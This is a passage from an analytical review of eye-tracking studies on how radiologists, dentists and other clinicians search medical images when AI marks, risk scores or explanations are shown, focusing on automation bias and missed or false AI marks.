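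Gommers and colleagues conclude that the AI made the search more efficient, because the radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas, looked at less of the remaining breast and became more accurate.

### Was the narrower search more efficient?

The types of error partly support this conclusion. The twelve radiologists missed a cancer in 165 of 900 readings without AI and in 115 with it. Gommers and colleagues sorted these misses into Kundel and Nodine's three categories, using one second of viewing time to separate recognition errors from decision errors. Their reported percentages imply that search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors from about 94 to 81. Most of the improvement therefore came from cancers that readers without AI had never looked at or had only glanced at, as the guidance account predicts.

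However, the error categories depend on how long the reader looked, and the AI marks attract the eye. Suppose a radiologist misses a cancer after looking at it for 0.8 seconds without AI, then misses it again after 1.5 seconds with AI. The first miss counts as a recognition error and the second as a decision error, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. This may explain some of the fall in recognition errors. The changes in the share of each error type were also too small to rule out chance.

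The gain in accuracy fits the substitution account just as well. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help, so a radiologist who stopped looking at the mammograms and copied the AI's scores would also have improved. Only cases the AI got wrong could distinguish the two accounts.

The AI rated 59 of the 75 cancers very high risk, 12 medium-high, 4 intermediate and none low. It rated 47 of the 75 women without cancer low risk. A radiologist in this study could therefore move quickly through every low-risk examination without missing a cancer. But in a real screening programme some cancers get low scores, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that lower coverage could increase the risk of missing them.

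The study comes closest to showing false reassurance in the four intermediate cancers. Radiologists recalled the women with these cancers in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. Eight radiologists recalled one of the women, a 50-year-old, without AI, but only four did with it. A difference of three readings is too small to support a general conclusion, but it is in the direction we would expect from substitution.

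Jessie Gommers told RSNA that the risk of erroneous AI information is relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. A low error rate limits the harm if radiologists substitute the AI's reading for their own, but it isn't evidence of whether they do.

#### Gaze before and after the click

In the AI session, radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before they switched the marks on and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a comprehensive first search followed by a closer look at the marked regions. They suggest that showing marks on request helps radiologists keep their own search strategy and may limit automation bias.

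The time to first fixation is consistent with this. The radiologists reached the lesion after about three and a half seconds in both sessions, so they seem to have started searching in much the same way. But a second look at a mammogram would probably cover less than the first even without marks, because the reader has already searched it. The study had no unaided condition in which readers paused partway through and then continued, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 7.5% to 4.7% the marks caused.

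The radiologists also probably did not search fully before the click. The 7.5% they covered is only about two-thirds of the 11.1% they covered when reading without AI. They may have stopped early because they knew the marks were one click away, or because they already knew what to expect from the risk category. If so, the AI had replaced part of their search before they saw any marks. This would be a problem for designs that rely on an independent first look, since the radiologist would know that help was coming.

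#### Differences between readers

The figures for each reader in Gommers's thesis show almost no relationship between the change in a radiologist's coverage with AI and the change in their accuracy. Across the twelve radiologists, the correlation between the change in coverage and the change in AUC is about −0.02. If narrower search caused the gain in accuracy, the radiologists whose coverage fell most should have gained most. The radiologist with the largest gain in AUC, from 0.90 to 0.97, covered slightly more of the breast with AI (12.6%, up from 11.8%). The radiologist with the largest drop in coverage, from 16.3% to 11.1%, also improved, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only twelve readers, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship, but the data give no reason to think that looking at less tissue helped.

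Longer gaze on the lesion is not a reliable sign of better reading either. In an earlier experiment in the same thesis, thirteen radiologists read these mammograms without AI in several orders. When the mammograms ran from the least to the most dense breasts, the radiologists spent a median of 3.7 seconds on the lesion, compared with 4.6 seconds in random order, but their average AUC was slightly higher (0.93 compared with 0.92).

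This earlier experiment also supplied the unaided readings for the AI study, so the twelve radiologists had already read the 150 mammograms three times when they began the AI session. They had received no feedback, but people can learn where to look in a familiar picture without consciously remembering it. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results. They point out that studies with a balanced order of sessions have found similar gains in accuracy from AI, which supports the accuracy result but not the fall in coverage.

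### The opposite result on chest X-rays

Matsumoto and colleagues found that coverage rose when radiologists had AI marks. The three radiologists read the chest X-rays first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The gaze results include only correctly marked nodules.

| | Gommers and colleagues | Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the marks appeared | After a click | Immediately |
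| Session with marks | Second | First |
| Effect of AI on reading time | No clear change | 4.9 s longer |
| Effect on time to first fixation on the lesion | No clear change | 1.3 s shorter |
| Effect on gaze on the lesion | 1.0 s longer | 1.3 s longer |
| Effect on coverage | 11.1% down to 9.5% of the breast | Up by 10.5 percentage points of the lungs |

Matsumoto and colleagues describe the pattern as finding the nodule fast and then verifying it thoroughly. They suggest that the effect of AI prompts may vary with the type of image and task. It may also depend on when the marks appear. A box visible from the start can draw the eye to a nodule sooner, but a mark that appears after a click often comes when the radiologist has already found the lesion.

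The radiologists' beliefs about the AI could matter too. The chest radiologists expected the AI to miss a fifth of nodules, so they had good reason to search the rest of the lungs. The twelve breast radiologists used a commercial product that turned out to be almost always right on their cases. If expected reliability affects how widely people search, the same display could increase coverage in one hospital and reduce it in another.

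Session order could explain the difference in coverage more simply. In both studies, the radiologists covered less of the image in the later session, which had AI in the mammography study and no AI in the chest X-ray study. Familiarity with the images could therefore have lowered coverage in both. The radiologists looked at lesions longer with AI whether the AI session came first or second, so order can't explain that result. This makes the longer gaze the more secure finding, though it is also the one that both guidance and substitution predict.

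The three chest radiologists also read at very different speeds. The one who agreed with 99% of the correct boxes took a median of 5.2 seconds per X-ray with boxes, while the other two took 14.6 and 13.2 seconds. The same radiologist took only 4.4 seconds without boxes, so the speed was mostly habit. Without the unaided session, it could easily have been mistaken for a sign that the radiologist accepted the boxes without much checking.

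Researchers can separate the effect of AI from the effect of order by varying which session comes first. Gommers did this in a later experiment with nine radiologists, but has not yet analysed the gaze data. The radiologists' accuracy fell when the AI's results were poor.

### Marks that dentists could switch on and off

An earlier study avoided the problem of session order by mixing X-rays with and without AI in one session. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 dentists looking for tooth decay on bitewing X-rays, which show the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth. Each dentist examined 20 X-rays in random order and drew slips of paper to decide which ten would come with AI. For those ten, the dentist could switch a coloured overlay of the AI's findings on and off.

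The dentists had the overlay on for an average of 24% of their viewing time, ranging from about 13% to 50%. They first switched it on after 47 seconds on average, or 44% of the way through the task. Castner and colleagues conclude that the dentists used the AI as a second reviewer. They searched the image themselves, then probably used the AI to confirm what they had found.

Dentists varied widely around this average. The standard deviation for the time of the first switch-on was 32 percentage points, so some dentists must have turned to the AI near the beginning and others near the end. For example, one dentist switched the overlay on early and left it on, while another waited and then switched it on and off repeatedly. The first dentist had much less opportunity to search the image independently.

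The AI's findings also appeared in a panel beside the X-ray, which contained a list of them and a map of the teeth. A dentist who read the list before switching on the overlay would already have known what the AI had found, so the time of the first switch-on is an imperfect measure of how long the dentists searched independently.

The dentists spent more time on the controls and panels when AI was available, but no less time on the X-ray. They looked at the controls and panels for a median of 5.5 seconds with AI and 2.3 without. The median time on the X-ray was 54 seconds with AI and 49 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The whole task took 109 seconds with AI and 87 without. That difference could also be due to chance (P = 0.07), though Castner and colleagues warn that small delays could add up over a working day.

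The dentists also looked back and forth between the AI's list of findings and the X-ray. In the 179 usable recordings with AI, their gaze moved from the list to the X-ray 912 times and from the X-ray to the list 896 times, or about five times in each direction per X-ray. In the 170 recordings without AI, where that part of the screen was empty, the totals were 131 and 127.

This is what we would expect if the dentists were checking the AI's claims against the image. But Castner and colleagues treated the whole X-ray as one area of interest, so a gaze transition from "decay on this molar" to the X-ray counts the same whether the dentist looked at that molar or another tooth. The evidence that clinicians don't simply substitute the AI's output for the image is stronger here than in the mammography study, because the dentists looked at the X-ray for at least as long with the AI as without it,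 and the order of the readings can't explain that. It doesn't show whether they searched the unmarked teeth as carefully as they would have without the AI.

### The order in which radiologists scan an image

Coverage and dwell time don't measure the order in which a person looks at things. Many radiologists learn to check a chest X-ray in a fixed order so they don't miss a region, and an AI mark might interrupt this routine. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues tested this with six radiology residents, whom they call novices, and six expert chest radiologists. The participants read 50 chest X-rays under three conditions (before AI, with AI and after AI). In the AI condition, a commercial product added visual annotations and confidence scores.

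The researchers divided each X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid and recorded the sequence of squares where fixations fell. If each square has its own symbol, each sequence becomes a string, and the researchers can compare two sequences the way a spelling checker compares two words.

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one symbol. Longer strings offer more opportunities for differences, so the normalized version divides the number of edits by the length of the longer string:

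$$d(s,t) = \frac{\mathrm{lev}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)}$$

Here *s* and *t* are the two strings, lev is the number of edits, and the vertical bars give a string's length. The result runs from 0 for identical scans to 1 for scans that share nothing in the same order.

Suppose a radiologist looks at squares A, B, C and D on one occasion and at A, C, D and E on another. Turning ABCD into ACDE takes two edits, removing B and adding E at the end. Dividing by the length of the longer string, which is four, gives a Levenshtein distance of 2/4 = 0.5. Comparing the strings position by position would give a difference of 0.75, because only the first position matches. The Levenshtein distance is lower because it reflects that the radiologist skipped one square and otherwise continued in the same order.

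Belde and colleagues treated greater distances as a sign of less systematic viewing. Overall, viewing was significantly less systematic during and after AI use than before it. The change came from the novices, whose scans became markedly more dissimilar with AI and remained so afterwards. The experts showed no significant change. Belde and colleagues conclude that AI disrupted the novices' systematic search and recommend thinking carefully about using it in training.

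#### Is a less regular scan a worse one?

A less regular scan can still be thorough. If one radiologist looks at squares A, B, C and D and another looks at D, C, B and A, they have inspected the same tissue. Yet turning ABCD into DCBA takes four edits, so the normalized distance is 1, the maximum. Two identical scans have a distance of 0 even if both skip the square that contains the tumour.

Useful checking can also increase the distance. Suppose a novice scans the squares in the usual order, ABCD, then sees an AI mark in square B and goes back to inspect it. The scan is now ABCDB, which differs from the original by one edit in five places, or 0.2. The novice has skipped nothing and has taken a second look at a suspicious spot. On X-rays with marks in different places, these extra looks would make the scans less alike, as the guidance account would also predict.

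The squares are also large, about 5 cm across on a radiograph 35 cm wide, so two scans could count as identical even if one radiologist looked at the nodule and the other at healthy lung a few centimetres away.

A regular scan can still help readers, particularly beginners, because following the same route each time lets them tell when they have finished. If they jump between marks, they have to remember which areas remain. In dentistry, Castner and colleagues cite evidence that experts who scanned bitewing X-rays tooth by tooth recognised decay faster. But a routine is useful because it helps readers find abnormalities, so a change in sequence alone could be harmless or even helpful. Evidence that AI harmed the novices' search would have to include missed abnormalities or unsearched areas.

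#### What the fixed order of conditions does to the result

The third condition was a sensible addition because it tested whether the AI marks changed how novices scanned the images only while the marks were visible. Their scanning did not return to normal once the marks were gone, which could mean that they had picked up a new habit from reading with AI.

They could also have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. The condition before AI necessarily came first and the one after AI last, so any gradual change would produce the same pattern. By the third reading of the same 50 X-rays, the novices may have been tired or bored, or familiar enough with the images to go directly to the abnormalities. They may also have become better at reading chest X-rays and less dependent on a routine.

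The experts' stability makes a cause that would affect everyone equally, such as equipment drift, less likely. It is weaker evidence against learning or fatigue, because beginners have more to learn and may tire sooner. A comparison group of novices who read the X-rays three times without AI would show how much repetition alone changes the way they scan the images.

The experts' result is also consistent with the fall in coverage among the experienced breast radiologists, because an expert can visit regions in the usual sequence while covering less of each one. With only six experts, a modest change in sequence could have gone undetected.

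### Gaze on the image and on the report

Some AI systems help radiologists by filling in the report, so the AI's output appears beside the image instead of on top of it. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight readers reported on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care patients, with the X-ray on the right of the screen and the report on the left.

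The readers reported on the X-rays in three ways, with at least two weeks between sessions. First they typed a report in their own words. Then they filled in an empty template that asked about the severity of specific findings, such as fluid around the left lung. Finally they used the same template with the AI's answers already entered, which they could accept or change. The AI didn't put any marks on the X-rays.

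Four of the readers were novices, two of them medical students, and the other four were residents who had completed their radiography training. Khoobi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of six expert radiologists, using a weighted kappa. The kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences in severity more than small ones.

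| | Own words | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | | | |
| Gaze on the X-ray | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Gaze on the report | 13.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.1 s |
| Accuracy (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| **More experienced readers** | | | |
| Gaze on the X-ray | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Gaze on the report | 9.2 s | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |
| Accuracy (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

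We have to compare the empty and AI-filled templates to isolate the effect of the AI, because switching from free text to a template also changes how much the reader has to type. Khoobi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two templates in any gaze measure. With either template, novices spent about 74% of their fixation time on the X-ray and the more experienced readers spent about 61%, so the AI's answers did not draw a larger share of attention to the text.

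The absolute times are less reassuring, because the novices looked at the X-ray for about half as long with the AI-filled template as with the empty one. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that readers still gave the image sufficient time, since the fall in fixation time on the X-ray was not significant across all eight readers. But the study had only four novices and used a strict significance threshold of 0.01, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The more experienced readers' times barely changed, so using the AI doesn't seem to have taken their time away from the image.

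The order of the three sessions was fixed, as in the other radiology studies. The novices may have spent less time on the X-rays in the last session partly because they had seen them twice before. Practice is less likely to explain the rise in their accuracy, because accuracy didn't change between the first two sessions and then rose sharply when the AI's answers appeared.

In the same study, readers using either template concentrated on the central and lower parts of the lungs and gave less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the lungs and heart. The template had no field for findings such as a collapsed lung or abnormal bones. Even without AI, then, the form focused readers' gaze on the findings they had to report. If readers look at less of the image after an AI product is introduced, the cause may be the product's layout or questions, as well as trust in its answers.

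The novices must also have replaced some of the AI's correct entries with wrong ones, because the AI alone reached a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the novices who could edit its answers. The researchers had told them that the AI was a work in progress and might make mistakes, and six of the eight reported low trust in it. The novices seem both to have spent less time inspecting the X-ray and to have overruled the AI when it was right. Neither the guidance account nor the substitution account predicts this combination.

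## When the AI's marks are missing or wrong

A clinician can inspect an AI's mark on healthy tissue and reject it, but will catch a cancer the AI left unmarked only by searching the rest of the image and trusting a suspicion that the AI's marks don't support. The mammography study with twelve Dutch radiologists provided little evidence on missing marks, because the AI rated none of the cancers in the study low risk. Other researchers have deliberately chosen cases that the AI gets wrong.

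### Early experiments with unmarked targets

Long before the current AI products, hospitals used software called computer-aided detection (CAD) to mark suspicious spots on medical images. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that US hospitals adopted CAD widely, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

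One possible reason is that readers searched less carefully where CAD had placed no mark. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested this in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* They tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training who were looking for a target hidden in visual noise. Some had help from a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

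In the first of two experiments, CAD marks showed where a target might be. The marks improved detection overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed similar targets in searches without CAD. People using the marks also looked at a smaller share of the image. These results fit the substitution account.

In the second experiment, the marks helped people identify items rather than find them. People with CAD again looked at less of the image but, unlike in the first experiment, did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets.

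Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in a mammogram search task, where people were more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the CAD mark. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites both groups' work as evidence that over-reliance is strongest when marks are visible from the start and weaker when they appear after the reader has made an initial decision.

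Early work with clinical readers mostly measured the benefit of correct marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study in which 42 readers watched fly-through videos of the colon reconstructed from CT scans. Each of the 15 cases had one polyp. With CAD marks, readers identified the polyp 87% of the time, compared with 74% without, and their eyes reached it about a tenth of a second sooner. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, warned that readers who paid too much attention to the marks could miss an unmarked polyp, a question the team left to future studies.

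### Ten screening readers and 28 wrong suggestions

Taib and colleagues studied this question with mammograms (*Radiology*, July 2026). Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial system from Lunit, which outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

The researchers selected the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. Of the 40 women with cancer, the AI correctly marked 26 and missed 14. Of the 20 women without cancer, it falsely marked 14 and left 6 unmarked.

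| Cases the AI got wrong | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Fixations per second, same cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Median specificity, 14 healthy women with false marks | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |
| Fixation duration, same healthy women | 0.56 s | 0.54 s | 0.001 |

When reading whole cases, the typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers the AI had missed if working without it, but only five or six if working with it. Readers could therefore find most of these cancers on their own, but overlooked many of them when the AI gave no warning. This is the clearest evidence so far that clinicians can treat a missing mark as a reason to dismiss a case.

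Published accounts differ on which cases had shorter fixations. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the drop from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds for cancers that the AI missed, while the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports it for healthy women with false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks, which agrees with the abstract. The table follows the researchers' version, in which the only gaze change for missed cancers is a lower fixation rate.

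### How much of the fall in sensitivity can gaze explain?

The fixation rate fell by about 6%, and the duration of fixations in the false-mark cases fell by about 4%. Sensitivity to the missed cancers fell by 45% of its original value. The change in gaze looks far too small to explain the drop in sensitivity, and a rough calculation supports this.

Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks. Over 25 seconds, a fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 11.0 fixations instead of 11.8, or less than one fixation fewer per case. Now suppose that every fixation has the same independent chance *p* of revealing the cancer. The chance that a reader finds it in *n* fixations is

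$$S = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A sensitivity of 71% with 11.8 fixations implies that *p* is about 0.10. With 11.0 fixations, the same formula gives a sensitivity of 69%, so the lower fixation rate would explain about two points of the 32-point drop. For sensitivity to drop to 39%, fixations would have to fall below five.

A fixation that lands on the tumour is far more useful than one on healthy tissue. Across the 14 cancers, the typical reader would have made about ten fewer fixations and missed four or five more cancers. If the lost fixations would have landed on tumours, they could explain the whole fall in detection. The fixation rate can't rule this out because it doesn't measure where people looked. It also doesn't measure how long they looked. A reader who moved on five seconds sooner would have searched less of the image at the same rate.

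The fixation rate is also surprisingly low. People normally make several eye movements a second. In an experiment by Gommers, Dutch radiologists reading mammograms made about 52 fixations in 28 seconds, or nearly two a second. Taib and colleagues probably counted only some fixations, such as those above a minimum length or within certain areas. If so, the 6% fall they measured may not mean that participants searched 6% less.

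The abstract gives gaze measures only for whole cases, so we can't tell from it whether readers never looked at the missed cancers or looked and dismissed them. For that, we would need the gaze on each tumour, sorted by whether the reader reported it. Hall quotes the researchers attributing the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Pesapane goes further, writing that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism and that "the visual search itself contracted".

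The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because a lower fixation rate does not necessarily mean that readers searched a smaller area. The small change in gaze makes it more likely that readers still looked at many of the cancers but judged them less suspicious without a mark. That would still be substitution, but through decision errors instead of search errors.

### Case selection, order and sample size

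The AI was wrong in 47% of Taib and colleagues' cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. Readers who noticed may have trusted it less than they would trust a product in daily use, in which case the study underestimates the effect of a missing mark. In an accompanying editorial, Paola Clauser similarly warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

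The selection also means we can't apply the 32-point fall to all cancers. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten. A 32-point fall in sensitivity for those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about three points, and a four-point gain on the rest would more than offset it. A hospital could therefore find more cancers overall while its radiologists became much worse at catching the ones the AI misses. The second editorial, by Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, argued for evaluating complete diagnostic systems instead of algorithms alone, which would take both effects into account.

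Cases that an AI gets wrong may also differ in difficulty from those it gets right. Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, sorted 60 mammograms by how hard they were for radiologists and for an AI. Fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both and longest on cases that were hard for both. Cases that were hard only for radiologists drew longer fixations than cases that were hard only for the AI. Simply comparing gaze between correct and incorrect AI suggestions would therefore mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the image's difficulty. Taib and colleagues avoided this by comparing each case with itself.

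But the researchers always ran the unaided round first. This order is unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity, because practice and familiarity would normally help readers find a cancer. It is a bigger problem for the gaze results, since people may need slightly fewer and shorter fixations on an image they have seen before. However, Hall quotes the researchers as finding that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, whereas familiarity should affect every case. This argument is weakened by having only six healthy women without marks. In the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, the marks could have attracted extra fixations and hidden any fall due to familiarity.

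The study was also a pilot with one vendor and ten readers, who had little experience of reading with AI. The fall in sensitivity is still large enough to take seriously, but the gaze changes are so small that a larger study with a randomised order could easily find something different.

### Why false marks seemed to help

The AI falsely marked 14 healthy women. The typical reader correctly cleared three of them without AI and five or six with it. It seems strange that accuracy improved with wrong advice. Readers may have inspected the marks and rejected them, but there are at least two other explanations.

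A mark with a low score may have reassured readers. The system displayed anything it scored at 10 or more, so a "false positive" in this study could be a region that the AI scored as only slightly suspicious. In an example reproduced by AuntMinnie, a healthy woman's mammogram had marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did with it. A reader already worried about the area may have seen the 35 and concluded that it was probably harmless. That reader would have been following the AI, even though the study counts the AI's suggestion as wrong and the reader as having resisted it.

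The other explanation is that the readers recalled fewer women in general when they had AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if their ability to recognise cancer stayed the same. The typical reader recalled 11 of the 14 falsely marked women without AI and eight or nine with it, a fall of about 2.5. Among the 14 cancers the AI missed, recalls fell by about 4.5. If the fall of 2.5 measured a general reluctance to recall, that reluctance would account for a little over half of the fall of 4.5, and the missing marks for the rest. This split is very rough because the figures are medians from small groups of cases.

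*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* provides some support for a general shift. Its test set also had an unusually high share of cancers, and AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut their reading time by 38%. Unaided readers may recall too many women in such test sets because they expect to find cancer. Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' set had cancer, whereas Gommers puts the share in the Dutch screening programme at fewer than one in a hundred.

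Readers using AI still wrongly recalled about 60% of the women it had falsely marked, so the rise in specificity is also less impressive than it sounds. Hall nevertheless concludes that scepticism towards AI marks appears reasonably well calibrated.

#### False marks can mislead less experienced readers

False marks did more harm in other studies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of the brain's blood vessels, without eye tracking. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected these readers from false marks, which may help explain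 why the veterans in Taib and colleagues' study coped with them. It did not protect those veterans when marks were missing. Experience with the task is also not the only influence, since AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that breast radiologists in a simulation often followed wrong recommendations.

An experienced reader can reject a false mark but still spend time looking at it. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) studied doctors examining the colon with a camera. False marks drew their gaze in 49% of observations from recorded videos and 65% of those during live procedures. In the live procedures, the median mark was visible for 267 milliseconds but held the doctor's attention for 1,100 milliseconds. In the recordings, the median mark was visible for 33 milliseconds, about one frame of ordinary video, but held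 attention for a full second.

Such brief flashes probably attract the eye before the doctor can decide whether they deserve attention, so looking at a false mark is poor evidence that a clinician believes it. Despite the distraction, the doctors looked at real lesions 99% of the time with marks, compared with 98% without them.

Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their systems to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. For any given AI, these recommendations conflict, because lowering the score at which a mark appears will reveal more cancers but also put more marks on healthy tissue. Only a more accurate AI could reduce both missed cancers and false marks.

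### Showing marks immediately or on request

If marks replace the reader's own search, showing the marks later might help. Gommers tested this in chapter 6 of the thesis with nine Dutch radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Each radiologist read all the mammograms in three ways, in randomly ordered sessions at least 18 days apart.

In one session there was no AI. In another, the radiologist saw the AI's overall risk category when they opened the examination but had to click to see the marks. In the third, the category and marks both appeared immediately. An eye tracker recorded all the sessions, but the thesis reports only accuracy, reading time and preferences.

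The AI marked regions that scored 43 or more out of 100. Gommers counted a result as poor if the score was below 43 for a woman with cancer, or at least 43 for a healthy woman. There were 48 such examinations, and the percentages in the thesis imply that nine were missed cancers and 39 were false alarms.

| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, 102 examinations the AI got right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
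| AUC, 48 examinations the AI got wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Missed cancers recalled, of 81 readings | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Falsely marked women cleared, of 351 readings | 211 | 199 | 201 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that radiologists usually rated the healthy women as more suspicious than the women with cancer. This happened even without AI, because the 48 examinations combined cancers that looked harmless with healthy breasts that looked suspicious. The group was constructed so that the AI ranked every woman with cancer below every healthy woman. A radiologist who copied its scores would therefore have had an AUC of 0. In the other 102 examinations, copying would have given an AUC of 1. With AI, the radiologists moved partway towards its ranking in both groups. This raised their AUC in the 102 examinations and lowered it in the 48, and the changes were too large to be explained by chance.

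This makes the experiment strong evidence that the radiologists relied on the AI, especially since randomizing the order of sessions removes the main weakness of Taib and colleagues' design. But the evidence on recall decisions is weaker, because the fall from 22 correct recalls to 16 or 10 comes from only nine cancers and could be due to chance.

False marks did not improve specificity here. The radiologists cleared 60% of the falsely marked women without AI and 57% with either form of AI, a difference that could also be due to chance. The contrast with Taib and colleagues' results is consistent with both alternative explanations for those results. The Dutch marks all had scores of at least 43, so they offered less reassurance than a mark scored at 10. The Dutch radiologists also already cleared most of these women without AI, whereas the English readers recalled nearly 80% of theirs and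 had much more room to improve.

#### What the experiment can show about timing

Gommers found no significant difference in accuracy between showing marks on request and showing them at once, and concludes that radiologists are prone to automation bias in both cases. But the two designs were nearly identical when marks were missing. If no score in an examination reached 43, the software showed no marks and labelled the examination low risk. Radiologists who opened one of the nine missed cancers saw this label immediately in both AI sessions, and clicking the button would have revealed nothing more. The difference between 16 and 10 correct recalls (P = 0.058) therefore probably has little to do with when the marks appeared.

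So the experiment tested the timing of false marks but not of false reassurance. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and earlier laboratory work with CAD gives some reason to expect this to help. A fair test would hide both the risk category and the marks until the radiologist had recorded a decision. Gommers suggests further research on hiding the category at first.

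The radiologists' preferences wouldn't rule out such a design. All nine wanted AI support, and seven wanted the marks only on request. Three of those seven would also have liked to request the category.

### One radiologist who followed the boxes

The chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues shows that averages can hide large differences between readers. Each radiologist's accuracy on the 36 X-rays with missing or wrong boxes shows how much that radiologist depended on the boxes.

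| Correct answers without → with boxes, 12 cases per row | 11 years' experience | 5 years' experience | 1 year's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule with no box | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Nodule with a box in the wrong place | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| No nodule, but a false box | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |

The middle row is calculated from each radiologist's overall sensitivity. Across the three rows, the radiologist with five years' experience went from 23 correct answers to 4. The other two barely changed, with one going from 26 to 28 and the other staying at 23. All three had heard that the AI would miss a fifth of nodules, but the first still followed it almost completely.

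This was the same radiologist who agreed with 99% of the correct boxes. Missing and false boxes misled this radiologist about equally, unlike the readers in Taib and colleagues' study. The radiologist did worst on the 12 nodules where the AI put the box in the wrong place, finding eight of them when reading without boxes and none when reading with them. This would happen if the box drew attention to healthy tissue and the lack of a box on the real nodule suggested that nothing was there.

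This would have been hard to predict from the gaze data on correctly marked X-rays. With boxes, the radiologist looked at the nodule for a median of 1.1 seconds instead of 0.4, and their gaze covered 53% of the lungs instead of 47%. The other two radiologists also looked at the nodule longer and covered more of the lungs when boxes were shown. From the change in gaze alone, all three seemed to be using the boxes as a guide and still searching for themselves.

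The radiologist who followed the boxes was also the fastest of the three, and covered less of the lungs than the others in both sessions. Reading this way could make a person rely more on the marks, because they have less evidence of their own to check the marks against. But this radiologist found more nodules than either colleague when there were no boxes, so the habit did not reflect poor skill. We also can't tell from a single reader whether the habit caused the reliance.

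## Adding an explanation to the AI's diagnosis

Most of the experiments so far compared reading with AI marks to reading without AI. A mark gives the reader both the AI's verdict and a place to look, so those experiments can't separate their effects. To isolate what a visual explanation adds, researchers have to give people the AI's verdict every time and show the explanation only some of the time. They have done this with dermatologists diagnosing moles and with students inspecting chocolate bars.

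### Naming features instead of colouring pixels

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Tirtha Chanda and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center argue that heatmaps invite confirmation bias, which they designed their system to avoid. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will tend to assume that the AI used it, but the AI may have responded to a pen mark in the same area.

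Their system instead names and outlines dermoscopic features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images to train and test it. This first version based its diagnosis directly on the features, diagnosing melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma features.

Dermatologists often disagree about these features, though. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two clinicians' lists of features for the same lesion by doubling the number of shared features and dividing by the total length of both lists. Two clinicians who each name two features and share one would score 0.5. The average pair scored 0.28, and the average clinician's overlap with the AI was 0.27. The AI's explanations resembled a clinician's about as closely as another clinician's did. But because clinicians agree so little, a dermatologist who can't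 see a feature the AI names has only weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

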